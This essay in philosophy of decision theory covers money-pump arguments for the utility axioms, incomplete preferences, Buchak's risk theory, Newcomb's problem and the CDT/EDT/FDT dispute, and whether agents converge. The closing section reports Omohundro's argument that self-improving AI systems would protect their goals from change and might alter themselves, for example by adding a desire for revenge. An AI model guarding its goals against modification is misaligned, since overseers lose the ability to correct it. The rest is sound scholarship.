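Even if a money pump argument rules out cyclic preferences, it does not establish transitivity. Mongin (2012), in *The Extended Money Pump Argument*, points out that preferences can be intransitive without being cyclic. Somebody might be unable to taste the difference between one and two lumps of sugar in coffee, or between two and three, but able to taste the difference between one and three, and prefer the sweeter cup. If she cares only about taste, she has a preference only in the third pair. She is indifferent within the first two, so no dealer can charge her for swapping those cups.

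Gustafsson turns her preferences into a cycle by adding very small charges. The one-lump cup is free, the two-lump cup costs one cent and the three-lump cup costs two. If a cent is enough to decide between cups she likes equally, she prefers the first cup to the second and the second to the third. She still prefers the third to the first, because the difference in taste is worth more than two cents to her, so the dealer can pump her. But a cent might not be enough, and it wouldn't be for someone who lacks a preference because she can't compare the options at all.

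The trader with the vehicles could escape in a similar way, by keeping two of her preferences and having no view on whether the sedan is better than the sports car. She would still violate transitivity, but the dealer could no longer count on her to pay for the last swap. Gustafsson himself argues, in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, that the standard argument for transitivity fails if rational agents may have incomplete preferences.

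### The egg and the wedding album

The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms. *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe–Aumann Representation* (2026), which quotes him, shows that suitable incomplete preferences still have a mathematical representation, but it uses a family of utility functions.

Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), gives a test that separates incomparability from indifference. If you are indifferent between two pots of ten dollar bills, adding a dollar to one pot makes you prefer it. But you may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album, and still have none when somebody adds a dollar to the egg. You then have what Thornley and Gustafsson call a preferential gap, and your preferences are incomplete.

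Let A be the egg, A-minus the egg less a dollar, and B the album. You prefer A to A-minus, but you can't compare either of them with B. You start with A, and a dealer offers you B for it. You don't prefer A to B, so you might accept. He then offers you the egg back for the album and a dollar, which would leave you with A-minus. You don't prefer B to A-minus, so you might accept that too. If you make both trades, you end up with the egg you started with and a dollar less.

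Unlike the trader with the vehicles, you could have declined either offer without going against any of your preferences. Thornley suggests never taking an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. If you follow this rule, then once you have given up the egg, you won't accept the egg less a dollar, so you keep the album and have lost nothing by your own standards.

He also argues that the rule never makes you act against your preferences, as long as your strict preferences are transitive and you know which offers are coming. Suppose you have turned down the egg and now face two options, and the rule excludes the one you prefer because it is worse than the egg. By transitivity, the other option is also worse than the egg. But since you knew what was coming, you would have kept the egg.

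### Gustafsson's pump for completeness

Gustafsson has a more ingenious pump, meant to force an agent with incomplete preferences to pay. You start with the egg again. The dealer makes up to four offers and stops as soon as you accept one.

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

If you refuse all four, you keep the egg for free. Gustafsson's argument relies on a principle of precaution, under which you should not go on to a later choice if it might leave you worse off than stopping now and can't leave you better off.

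We can work backwards again. At the fourth offer, you can't compare the egg with the album less $1, so you might take either. At the third, going on might therefore leave you with the album less $1 and can't get you anything you prefer to the album, so you take the album. At the second, you are in effect choosing between the egg less $2 and the album, and you might take either. At the first, going on might therefore leave you with the egg less $2 and can't get you anything you prefer to the egg less $1, so you pay the dollar.

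If someone who follows Thornley's rule has refused to pay $1 for the egg, she would never pay $2 for it, and if she has refused the album, she would never take the album less $1. She can refuse every offer and end up with the egg.

Gustafsson would say that she has no reason to follow such a rule when the time comes, because only what she can still get should matter, and the album she refused is no longer on offer. He is probably right that rationality doesn't require her to stick to the rule. But it doesn't forbid this either, and none of her preferences count against it. People who have no preference about which side of the road to drive on still do well to stick to one side. Gustafsson also wants to show that rationality requires completeness, while Thornley is asking whether very capable agents would have complete preferences. If the question is what an agent loses by breaking the axiom,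 Thornley has the better argument. The agent does need a reliable memory for what it has turned down, but a civilisation that can cross the galaxy should easily have one.

Thornley's title refers to a claim that was common in writing on AI safety, that "coherence theorems" prove that any agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to follow a dominated strategy. He went through the cited theorems and found that none of them proves it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's don't refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest, since it connects avoiding dominated policies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The money-pump arguments have a wider scope, but they aren't theorems,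 because they rest on substantive premises like the ones above.

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) strengthens the defence of incompleteness. Under his rule, an agent considers the plans acceptable to it now and picks any that wasn't strictly worse than another of those plans at an earlier point. He proves that an agent following this rule never has to accept a sure loss and never drifts into one, even under uncertainty. The agent's preferences only have to avoid cycles that contain a strict preference, so they can be incomplete and even not fully transitive.

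Petersen responds to the worry that, after enough choices, such an agent would end up behaving as if its preferences were complete. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay we can predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have set off for the water. He also proves that when an agent meets options it hadn't foreseen, some sets of options stay unranked however many choices it makes. A commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that his approach just moves all of the completion to the first step. The objection has some merit, since a mule that has made up its mind looks much like a mule that always preferred hay. But if the two mules do the same things, neither can be losing more than the other, which is a reason to doubt that incompleteness leaves an agent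 worse off.

### An argument against gaps without a dealer

Some arguments about completeness use no trades. Suppose you can't settle how to weigh apples against oranges, and any weighting from "only apples count" to "only oranges count" seems acceptable. You can have four of each for certain, or toss a coin for ten apples or ten oranges. If an apple has weight *w* and an orange has weight 1 − *w*, four of each is worth 4*w* + 4(1 − *w*) = 4, and the coin toss is worth ½ × 10*w* + ½ × 10(1 − *w*) = 5. The toss is better on every weighting, so on a natural theory of incomplete preferences, you should prefer it. But you don't prefer either ten apples or ten oranges to four of each, so whichever way the coin lands, you will have something you don't prefer to what you gave up.

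This breaks a principle called negative dominance, which permits preferring one lottery to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. In *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023), Harvey Lederman proves that over a rich enough range of options, incomplete preferences cannot satisfy both this principle and independence. He suggests keeping incomplete preferences and giving up independence. But in *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024), Tarsney, Lederman and Spears combine negative dominance with a principle about benefiting some people without making anyone worse off, to argue against many kinds of incompleteness. These results show that we can't keep incomplete preferences and all of these principles, but they don't settle which to give up. A civilisation could reasonably give up negative dominance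 instead, on the grounds that the coin toss is a good bet on every weighting.

### Buchak's case for caring about risk

Independence faces a different challenge, from people who know exactly what they want. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known case. Each column below represents an event and shows its probability.

| | 89% | 10% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
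| Nearly safe | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| 11% ticket | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| 10% ticket | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

Many people prefer Safe to Nearly safe, because they don't want to risk losing a certain million. They also prefer the 10% ticket to the 11% ticket, because they will probably get nothing either way and might as well try for the bigger prize. But the two pairs differ only in the 89% column, where both options in a pair pay the same. If we set the utility of $0 at 0, the first preference requires 0.11 × *u*($1 million) to be greater than 0.10 × *u*($5 million), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no assignment of utilities fits both preferences.

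A review of *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses: give up expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes. Someone might redescribe the $0 in Nearly safe as "nothing, after passing up a certain million", which brings back the problem of how finely to divide outcomes. In *Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak gives up expected utility theory. She thinks a rational agent may care about each outcome separately and also about "global" properties of a gamble, such as how bad its worst outcome is. Ahmed writes in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Buchak accepts maximising expected utility as one rational way to choose but denies that it is the only one.

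Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, calls Buchak's formula a "worst-case-up recipe". It starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. *Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) notes that if *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. A cautious agent might use *r*(*p*) = *p*². With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes, Safe is worth 1 and Nearly safe is worth 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 1 = 0.9901. The 11% ticket is worth 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121 and the 10% ticket 0.10² × 2 = 0.02. So the cautious agent has both of Allais's preferences, for an intelligible reason.

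Gustafsson replies with another pump. Suppose a coin toss will give this agent the 11% ticket on heads and Nearly safe on tails. After the toss, a dealer will offer, for $10, to swap the 11% ticket for the 10% ticket, or Nearly safe for Safe. She would accept either swap. But before the toss, her overall chances are the same with or without the swaps, at 45% for nothing, 50% for $1 million and 5% for $5 million. She can foresee that she will pay $10 without improving those chances. So if the dealer offers before the toss to go away for $5, she pays him, although she could have refused every offer and kept her original gamble for free.

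This is a real loss, and it doesn't depend on completeness. But resolute choice is a better defence here than it was for the cycle. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) shows how an agent can depart from expected utility and still avoid dominated strategies, by letting its choices depend on parts of the decision that are already past. An agent that cares about the shape of a whole gamble has at least some motive to plan for the whole gamble and stick to the plan. Gustafsson would answer that once the coin lands heads, tails is no longer possible and should no longer matter. Buchak and her critics disagree largely about whether it may matter, so the pump isn't a neutral way to settle their dispute. The 2013 paper also raises doubts about whether resolute choice is psychologically feasible, which is a fair worry about humans but could be a smaller one for agents that can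 bind themselves by law or machinery.

Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, extend the money-pump argument to people who prefer known chances to unknown ones. Suppose you would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on there being extraterrestrial life, and would rather bet on tails than on there being no such life. You are about to learn whether "heads" and "life" have the same truth value. If they do, the bets on heads and on life pay out in the same cases, as do the bets on tails and on no life, so you will be indifferent within each pair. If they don't, the bet on life pays out when the coin lands tails, and the bet on no life pays out when it lands heads. If you then like tails at least as much as heads, you will like the bet on life at least as much as the bet on heads. If you prefer heads, you will prefer the bet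 on no life to the bet on tails. So whatever you learn, you will lose at least one of your original preferences, and a dealer can exploit that.

Their argument assumes that your preferences are complete and transitive, and that you ignore possibilities ruled out by what you have learned. This last assumption is weaker than the ban on Allais's preferences. Elga and Gustafsson note that it is compatible with many theories that permit those preferences, including Buchak's. An agent can still escape by sticking to a plan, but can't escape just by adopting a new theory of ambiguity.

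### Which axioms have the strongest claim

Of the axioms, the ban on cyclic preferences has the strongest claim to follow from the losses that come with breaking it. The argument assumes an agent that minds losing some resource, would give up a little of it to get what it prefers, and cares more about what it ends up with than about how it got there. Nearly any agent with projects in the physical world is like this about most things. Full transitivity also requires that the agent can compare its options, and that when it likes two of them equally, adding a small enough amount of the resource to one makes it prefer that one.

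Gustafsson's money pump for the weakest version of independence doesn't assume completeness, but his argument for the version in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does. Both arguments also assume that the agent, at each point, cares only about what can still happen. A civilisation that judged each plan as a whole and could stick to it might violate independence for ever at no cost.

Continuity has less support. Gustafsson concedes that he has only "almost a money-pump argument" for it. Someone who won't accept any chance of sudden death for a second candy bar will pay a fixed sum to remove a risk of death, however small. When the risk is tiny, they get almost nothing for their money, but they do remove a real risk. The axiom suits agents for whom no aim takes absolute priority over the others. A civilisation that did give one aim absolute priority could say that removing even a tiny risk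 to that aim was worth the payment.

Of the four axioms, completeness is the least supported by the costs of breaking it. It requires an agent to be able to weigh all its aims against each other, but an agent that can't do this need not lose anything as a result. If our civilisation never decides whether it prefers a second library to a second moon, it can choose either, remember what it turned down, and be no worse off by its own standards.

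## Whether one decision theory is the correct one

Even if our distant civilisation has coherent preferences, it still has to choose between CDT, EDT and FDT. Supporters of these theories agree about how much money agents will make from Newcomb's predictor but disagree about what an agent should do. In *Realism and Rationality*, Ben Garfinkel considered an agent that takes only the opaque box. He thought pretty much everyone accepts that this agent will probably have a million dollars, that it would have had more if it had taken both boxes and their contents had stayed the same, and that it would not have had more if it had been a two-boxer from birth.

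### The argument from wealth

One-boxers argue that their choice is the rational one because they usually leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers usually leave with a thousand. David Lewis (1981), in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, replied for the causal theorists that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it wasn't there when they chose.

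*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) quotes a version of the problem by the philosopher James Joyce that makes it easier to sympathise with Lewis. A rich psychologist stops you on Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. Last Friday, he paid a million dollars into your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill, and nothing if he expected you to accept it. Your balance is already fixed, so turning down the bill won't increase it.

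Lewis explains how the wiser agent could end up poorer. If a billionaire gave a fortune to everyone who failed an arithmetic test, the rich would be bad at arithmetic, and nobody would infer that their answers were right. But we can mark an arithmetic test without looking at who got rich. One-boxers deny that their choice is a mistake, so Lewis's reply will only satisfy people who already think it is one.

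The argument also counts against EDT. If both boxes are transparent, you can see whether the million is there, and taking one box is no longer evidence about it. Followers of EDT, like followers of CDT, will then take both boxes. An accurate predictor will foresee this, so they will nearly always find the second box empty. Followers of FDT take one box even here, and nearly always find a million. Anyone who judges theories by wealth therefore has a reason to prefer something like FDT to EDT.

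Greene thinks the two sides are imagining different experiments. If we vary the act and hold the prediction fixed, everyone who takes both boxes does $1,000 better. If we vary the agent's decision theory and let the predictor respond, agents whose theory recommends one box do far better. Greene favours testing theories rather than acts, and compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who tests drugs by their effects. But both experiments measure results, so caring about results isn't enough to choose between them.

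Causal theorists can also count money differently. In *Riches and Rationality*, Gallow has a two-boxer conclude that rationality shows in the wealth an agent creates in the long run, not in the wealth it has. Taking both boxes looks good by that standard, since it adds $1,000 to whatever the predictor left. *Richness and rationality* (2018) also argues that the argument from wealth doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate. That seems right, because the argument is much stronger if you already think an agent should be the sort that predictors reward than if you think it should make the best of what it finds.

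### Eight meanings of "better"

*Decision Theory Anti-realism* turns this kind of stalemate into an argument that there is no fact to find. It compares the dispute to a debate about the best programming language, as opposed to one about the chemical structure of benzene. It seems clear enough that one theory is better than another if its recommendations lead to better outcomes. According to the essay, this only seems clear because different ways of making it precise agree in everyday life. It lists eight things that "X is a better theory than Y" could mean:

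1. If a miracle changed an agent's act at the moment of choice, acting as X recommends would turn out better.
2. Agents who in fact tend to act as X recommends do better.
3. Agents who in fact reason with X do better.
4. If a miracle changed an agent's make-up at the start of its existence, a make-up that led it to act as X recommends would turn out better.
5. If a miracle changed an agent's make-up at that point, a make-up that led it to reason with X would turn out better.
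6. Agents whose make-up inclines them to adopt X do better.
7. Programmers who build agents that favour X's choices produce agents that do better.
8. Programmers who themselves accept X produce agents that do better.

We can apply three of these to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Suppose first that a miracle changes the act. The predictor has already either filled the opaque box or left it empty, and it couldn't have foreseen a miracle. Taking both boxes, as CDT recommends, therefore gets $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds.

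Without miracles, the comparison is between agents who actually take one box and agents who actually take two. The one-boxers end up with $979,000 more on average, so EDT's recommendation does better. The essay remarks that EDT is more or less defined as recommending whichever choice wins this comparison.

Finally, suppose the miracle comes earlier and changes the agent's make-up before the predictor studies it. Turning a two-boxer into a one-boxer then raises the agent's expected winnings by the same $979,000. But this comparison can give a different result from comparing actual agents, as it does when a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Actual smokers get cancer more often than other people, so comparing actual agents favours EDT's advice not to smoke. If a miracle at birth gave someone a disposition to smoke without changing whether they had the lesion, that person would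 enjoy smoking and be no more likely to get cancer.

| What we compare | Better in Newcomb's problem | Better in the lesion case | Theory that recommends both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts that a miracle changes | Take both boxes | Smoke | CDT |
| Agents who actually act in each way | Take one box | Don't smoke | EDT |
| Decision-making dispositions that a miracle changes at the start | Take one box | Smoke | FDT |

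So each of the three theories is best on some reading of "better". The remaining readings lead to different conclusions in stranger cases. For example, a predictor might fine anyone who reasons with EDT but not people who take one box on a whim. It would then be better to act as EDT recommends than to reason with it.

The essay also doubts that an agent in Newcomb's problem has a choice in the ordinary sense, since the problem treats the act as free while assuming that somebody could predict it. It imagines a "Floating Decision Theory", which tells people who fall off the Empire State Building to float gently to the ground. Floating would be better than hitting the street, but that doesn't make the theory a good one. A commenter replied that floating would be the right choice if it were possible, and that a theory isn't defective for recommending an option that nobody ever has. The commenter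 has a point, and an act can also be predictable and still be a choice, as when a friend refuses to eat a spider.

The list of eight meanings is more convincing, and it is a serious problem for anyone who thinks that a decision theory is correct because it produces the best outcomes. We can often calculate the answer, but only after we pick a meaning. A realist can reply that one of the eight comparisons settles what an agent should do. Causal theorists would choose the one in which a miracle changes the act, because an agent can choose its act but not what it was like last week. The essay doesn't claim to rule this out, but it leaves the burden of proof with the realists. It says that even a precise meaning hidden in our ordinary use of words would tell us nothing important about the world, though few realists think they are looking for a fact about words.

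### Performance measures and the comparison with chemistry

Caspar Oesterheld, another decision theorist, argues more generally that there is no agreed measure of how well a decision theory performs, even on one particular problem. He suspects that choosing a measure is about as hard as choosing a theory, because it is fairly easy to match each plausible measure with a plausible theory.

Garfinkel gives the prisoner's dilemma as an example. In a version from the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, the police arrest a woman and her clone, and each cares only about her own sentence. If both stay silent, each serves one year, and if both confess, each serves five. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves ten. Suppose both start with an algorithm that stays silent, and we ask whether an algorithm that confesses would do better. If we give the new algorithm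 to only one of them, she serves no time instead of a year. If we give it to both, each serves five years instead of one. The answer therefore depends on whether we imagine changing one agent's algorithm or both.

If we tried to avoid imaginary worlds by releasing agents of each kind into a simulated one and seeing who got rich, the winner would depend on how many predictors, clones and blackmailers we put in it. Some measures may still be better than others, but a person who offers "performance" as a neutral test has probably already chosen a measure that favours one theory.

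Jessica Taylor, commenting on *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, was more optimistic. She compared decision theory to the study of materials, which people before modern chemistry understood through the four classical elements, metalworking, distillation, cooking and alchemy. Each approach helped with some tasks, and it might have seemed that no single account could ever be best. Then chemists discovered elements and molecules, which gave them a far more accurate and useful account than any before. Taylor thought decision theory had already made some progress of this kind, with probability theory, von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility theory and the Nash equilibrium. She expected more because the field was still so confused and had recently moved so fast.

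Another commenter replied that the comparison works only if the aim of decision theory is to build useful agents, as chemists wanted to make useful materials. But people who argue over whether EDT commits us to cooperating with agents elsewhere in the multiverse seem to be looking for an independent fact about rationality. Alchemists and chemists also both wanted to know what would happen when they heated a substance, so they could recognise a better theory, whereas supporters of CDT and EDT already agree about what will happen.

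Taylor may still be right that there is more structure to discover. *The entangled dimensions of decision theory* maps decision theories along three axes, including how to score a gamble and how choices made before receiving information should relate to later ones. Theorems rule out some combinations. Alien theorists could presumably prove the same theorems and draw the same map, but the map might not show which theory to follow.

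### Whether an anti-realist can call a theory correct

Garfinkel wrote with the rationalist community in mind, a largely online movement that Yudkowsky's writing did much to shape. It seemed to him that many of its members deny that there are normative facts, yet he often saw people there argue that CDT and EDT are incorrect and that FDT or something like it is correct. This puzzled him, because if there are no normative facts, no decision theory is correct. He compared it to an atheist enthusiastically following theologians' debates about which god is the true one.

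One reply is that such people are speaking loosely. A commenter, ESRogs, pointed out that a physicist can say two things happened at the same time without denying relativity. We understand the physicist to mean "at roughly the same time, for somebody on Earth". Similarly, "you should update your beliefs by Bayes's rule" may be short for the claim that doing so produces the most accurate beliefs, plus a guess that the listener wants accurate beliefs.

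This works well for much of what people say about rationality, but less well for Newcomb's problem. "If you want the most money, take one box" looks like practical advice with a stated aim, but causal theorists share that aim and think taking one box gets you $1,000 less. The two sides disagree about what counts as pursuing the aim well. If they specify which comparison they mean, such as actual one-boxers against actual two-boxers, the disagreement disappears. Either they have been meaning different things for half a century or they disagree about something normative.

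Wei Dai, who wrote *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, objected that few people reject all normative facts, and that more often they are realists about rationality and reject only moral facts. Garfinkel answered that the usual objections to moral facts, that they would be mysterious and we could hardly know about them, apply equally to facts about what is rational. He is right, so anyone who rejects only moral facts needs an argument for treating the two differently.

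Garfinkel also observes that if anti-realism is true, it can't be true that we *should* believe it. An anti-realist can accept this, since a claim can be true even if nobody ought to believe it. Another commenter asked for an explanation of what aliens who don't believe in induction are doing wrong that doesn't assume the standards they reject. We could ask the same about a civilisation of two-boxers. We might show them the one-boxers' millions, but the two-boxers would already know about the money and could answer as Lewis did.

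### Criteria of rightness and the Bomb case

Part of the confusion arises because "decision theory" can mean either a criterion of rightness, which states what makes an act right, or a decision procedure (an algorithm), which an agent uses to choose. William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, illustrates the difference with chess. The criterion for winning is checkmating your opponent, but a good procedure for winning includes rules such as not bringing your queen out too early.

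Philosophers who defend CDT usually mean it as a criterion. Garfinkel is confident that if you asked them what algorithm to put in a machine that will face many Newcomb problems and can't modify itself, they wouldn't suggest one that always acts as CDT recommends. They would want it to one-box, because building a one-boxer would have better effects. So the wealth of one-boxers need not be a problem for these philosophers, since it is evidence about which algorithm to build, and CDT also recommends building a one-boxer.

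Yudkowsky and Soares often defend FDT by pointing to how much utility its followers get. MacAskill thinks they are mostly looking for the best procedure to run over a lifetime. Which procedure is best depends on what the world is like. If people burned FDT's followers at the stake, it would be better to follow something else. The calculations in CDT, EDT and FDT are also too long for any human to do from moment to moment, so the best procedure for us would be a collection of rough rules.

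MacAskill also thinks FDT gives terrible advice in a case he calls Bomb. You are the last person in the universe, and you must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of you to see which box you would take. She put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and otherwise left it empty. She left a note saying she predicted you would take the right box. Her chance of being wrong was one in a trillion trillion.

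CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. FDT recommends taking the left box, even though you can see the bomb in it, because if your procedure outputs "left", then the simulation almost certainly did too, so there would be no bomb and you would save $100. MacAskill proposes that when you are certain what each act will bring you, you should take the one with the best payoff. He considers this one of the most basic constraints on a decision theory, and FDT violates it.

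Abram Demski replied on behalf of a close relative of FDT, updateless decision theory (UDT). Under UDT, an agent picks a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to each thing it might observe. It picks the one with the highest expected utility by the probabilities it held before observing anything. An agent that always takes the left box, whatever it sees, burns to death once in 10²⁴ cases and otherwise pays nothing, while an agent that always takes the right box pays $100 every time. Taking the left box is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 × 10²⁴, which is far more money than exists.

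MacAskill objected that this standard would give silly advice. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but you have now tasted both and prefer hummus. By your earlier probabilities, you should apparently still choose avocado. Demski answered that the best policy, even by those probabilities, is to eat whichever you turn out to prefer. That answers the objection, because UDT lets you respond to what you learn. Its advice differs from ordinary advice only when somebody's prediction of your response affects what you find.

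Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't say what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw an empty left box, it would have taken that box. A bomb in front of you would then mean that the predictor had made one of her very rare mistakes, and UDT would also recommend paying. The Bomb case therefore tests these theories only if the simulation saw a bomb too.

Demski is right that taking the left box is the better policy, and MacAskill is right that the person who carries it out in front of a real bomb dies to save $100. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to everything we can evaluate, including acts, rules and characters. We can then say that the best character for an agent sometimes leads it to perform the wrong act. The remaining dispute is whether a good policy makes the acts that follow from it right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) proposes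 treating this as a question about cooperating with your past self, which it says gives the same recommendations as FDT-style theories and is much less counterintuitive. On this view, the person facing the bomb resembles someone deciding whether to keep a promise that will hurt her, or an agent that resolves to stick to a plan when a dealer tries to money-pump it. Whether she has a reason to go through with it is still a normative question, but a more familiar one.

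### Schwarz's review

Schwarz refereed the FDT paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms. In one of his cases, a blackmailer will keep quiet for $1 about an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. She is extremely good at predicting who will pay, and you are certain never to face a situation like this again. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. Under FDT, you should refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people who would refuse.

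The case for refusing depends on how well the blackmailer predicts. Suppose ruin is as bad for you as losing $1 million, and she approaches everyone who would pay. A policy of paying costs $1. A policy of refusing has a smaller expected loss only if she approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. If she predicts that accurately, refusing is the better policy, but paying is still the better act for anyone she does approach.

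Schwarz admits that neither he nor Yudkowsky and Soares can prove their own judgement right from neutral premises. One reader of his review quoted an argument that if you are being blackmailed, you can't assume you are the real victim. According to the argument, you might be a hypothetical version of yourself whose response the blackmailer is considering, and your decision whether to pay determines which you are. Schwarz replied that he was sure he was real and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical.

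FDT's followers don't always get more utility, either. Schwarz imagines a man who knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man might well not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Under FDT, he should therefore have children and be miserable, whereas a follower of CDT would have none and be happier. Schwarz also notes that a CDT agent with enough pride would refuse to pay blackmail, because it would rather see both itself and the blackmailer ruined. The success of people who refuse to pay is therefore not evidence for FDT in particular.

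When a commenter argued that FDT's followers do better on average, Schwarz agreed that selfish followers often do. He preferred to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thought CDT generally does better by that test, but said he couldn't prove it was the better test. This is largely what we would expect if Oesterheld is right.

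Both critics also doubt that FDT gives definite advice. To evaluate an option you won't take, you have to suppose that your procedure outputs something it doesn't, which amounts to supposing that a false mathematical statement is true. Schwarz points out that in ordinary mathematics anything follows from such a supposition, including that the opaque box contains a round square. Yudkowsky and Soares treat this as an open problem. MacAskill asks us to consider a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever ours would show none, and vice versa. It might be running a different algorithm, or the same one in a country where the minus sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks there is no fact about which, beyond how we choose to interpret the display. If so, there may be no fact about whether a predictor is running your algorithm, and therefore no fact about what FDT recommends. That would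 make FDT a poor candidate for something that distant civilisations discover, unless somebody finds a good account of when two physical systems run the same algorithm. Demski thought that other decision theories face versions of these problems, and that FDT at least tries to confront them.

### Dai's six alternatives

Wei Dai doesn't think we know whether there is a fact about which decision theory is correct. *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives* sets out six possibilities he considers plausible.

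1. There are facts about what to prefer, just as there are facts about which decision theory to use. Species that build intergalactic civilisations tend to discover them all, so most intelligent beings have similar preferences.
2. There are facts about what everyone should value, but they motivate only part of each mind. Most intelligent beings end up with some shared moral values and some values of their own.
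3. There are no facts about what everyone should value, but there are facts about how to turn emotions, drives and circular preferences into a proper set of preferences.
4. There are no facts about that either, but each person who reflects for long enough will settle on one set of preferences.
5. Even one person's reflection could end in different places, depending on things like whether they had a cup of coffee first. There are still facts about what is rational.
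6. There are no normative facts at all, including facts about what is rational.

Dai's list separates agreement about values from agreement about decision theory. If his fifth possibility is true, civilisations across a galaxy could want entirely different things, and one decision theory would still be correct for all of them. He suggests that the sixth might be true if, for example, no decision theory does better than every other in every situation and there is no obvious or widely accepted way to decide which one wins overall.

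Skalse (2021) argues in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* that for any decision theory X, there is a problem in which some other theory does better. In this problem, you may take one of two boxes, but not both. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains nothing if X permits taking it and $2,000 if X doesn't, and you know this. If X recommends only the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If X recommends only the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while anyone who takes the transparent box gets $1,000. If X permits either, the opaque box is also empty, so an agent that always takes the transparent box never does worse than X's followers and sometimes does better.

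This problem is fair because it doesn't punish anyone for following X. The boxes have the same contents whoever is choosing, so Lewis's reply that the riches were never available doesn't work here. Whoever sets up the problem only needs to be able to work out what X recommends, not to predict the agent.

Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories don't face the same problem, since an agent that knows which theory it follows can predict its own choice and so has different beliefs from the others. This reply might work, but it would also rule out comparing followers of CDT and EDT in Newcomb's problem if they know which theory they follow. Another reply is that X might be right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers would get nothing if it recommended the opaque one. But we would hardly want to say that someone who follows another theory and gets $2,000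 has chosen wrongly. So the right act would depend on which theory you already follow, which would be odd for a law that applies to everyone.

Even if Skalse's argument succeeds, there could still be normative facts. No bridge design is best for every river, but an engineer can still choose the wrong one for a particular river. A decision theory could be correct because it does best overall, even if it loses in a few contrived cases, but to judge that we would need to know how much weight to give each situation. A commenter on *Realism and Rationality* raised this problem for the idea that a rational agent is one that tends to win. In a large enough universe, the same strategy wins in some places and loses in others, so we have to weight the places before we can say who wins overall. The commenter thought the right weighting might itself be a normative fact, one that nobody could discover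 by looking at who wins.

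## Whether different agents would converge through redesign or competition

Agents with different starting points might converge, meaning that they come to hold or follow the same decision theory, even if nobody can show that it is correct. An agent that could rewrite its own decision procedure would presumably pick the one it expected to serve it best, and perhaps the same one would serve nearly everybody best. Competition could also produce convergence if agents with worse rules lost out to agents with better ones until only the better rules remained.

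### Omohundro's argument about self-improvement

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007) that AI systems that improve themselves converge on a design that comes from von Neumann's work on economics. His reasoning applies to anything that has goals, limited resources and the power to change how it thinks, which would include a distant future civilisation.

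Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, argues that an agent has a strong reason to look for flaws in its decision procedure, because it would benefit from any improvement in every later choice. Cyclic preferences are one such flaw. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis may waste time and energy driving in circles, even if nobody uses a money pump on it. Markets and natural selection tend to remove only the flaws that competitors are currently exploiting. An agent that studies its own design can look for every flaw that anyone might ever exploit, and it will want to remove them all if that doesn't take too many resources. Omohundro thought that, in the limit, such an agent would maximise expected utility.

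Omohundro is right that redesign can reach further than competition, since a civilisation without enemies could still search its own preferences for cycles. But the last step of his argument is weaker, because it relies on the claim that any agent that doesn't maximise expected utility is open to exploitation. This isn't true of an agent that leaves some options unranked and remembers what it has turned down. Searching for losses would give that agent no reason to rank the remaining options.

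An agent that finds a flaw in its preferences may have several ways to fix it. The traveller can break the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and that choice determines whether Memphis, New York or Chicago ranks first. Omohundro also expected agents to protect their goals while they improved themselves, because an agent that loves books would not want to become one that burns them. So even if he is right, self-improving agents would come to choose in the same way but would still want different things.

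He allowed a few exceptions. In one, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent that did not previously want revenge gives itself a desire for it, even when taking revenge would make it worse off. It lets its enemies know so that they leave it alone. The agent changes itself because others can see what it is like and will respond to that, as also happens in Newcomb's problem.

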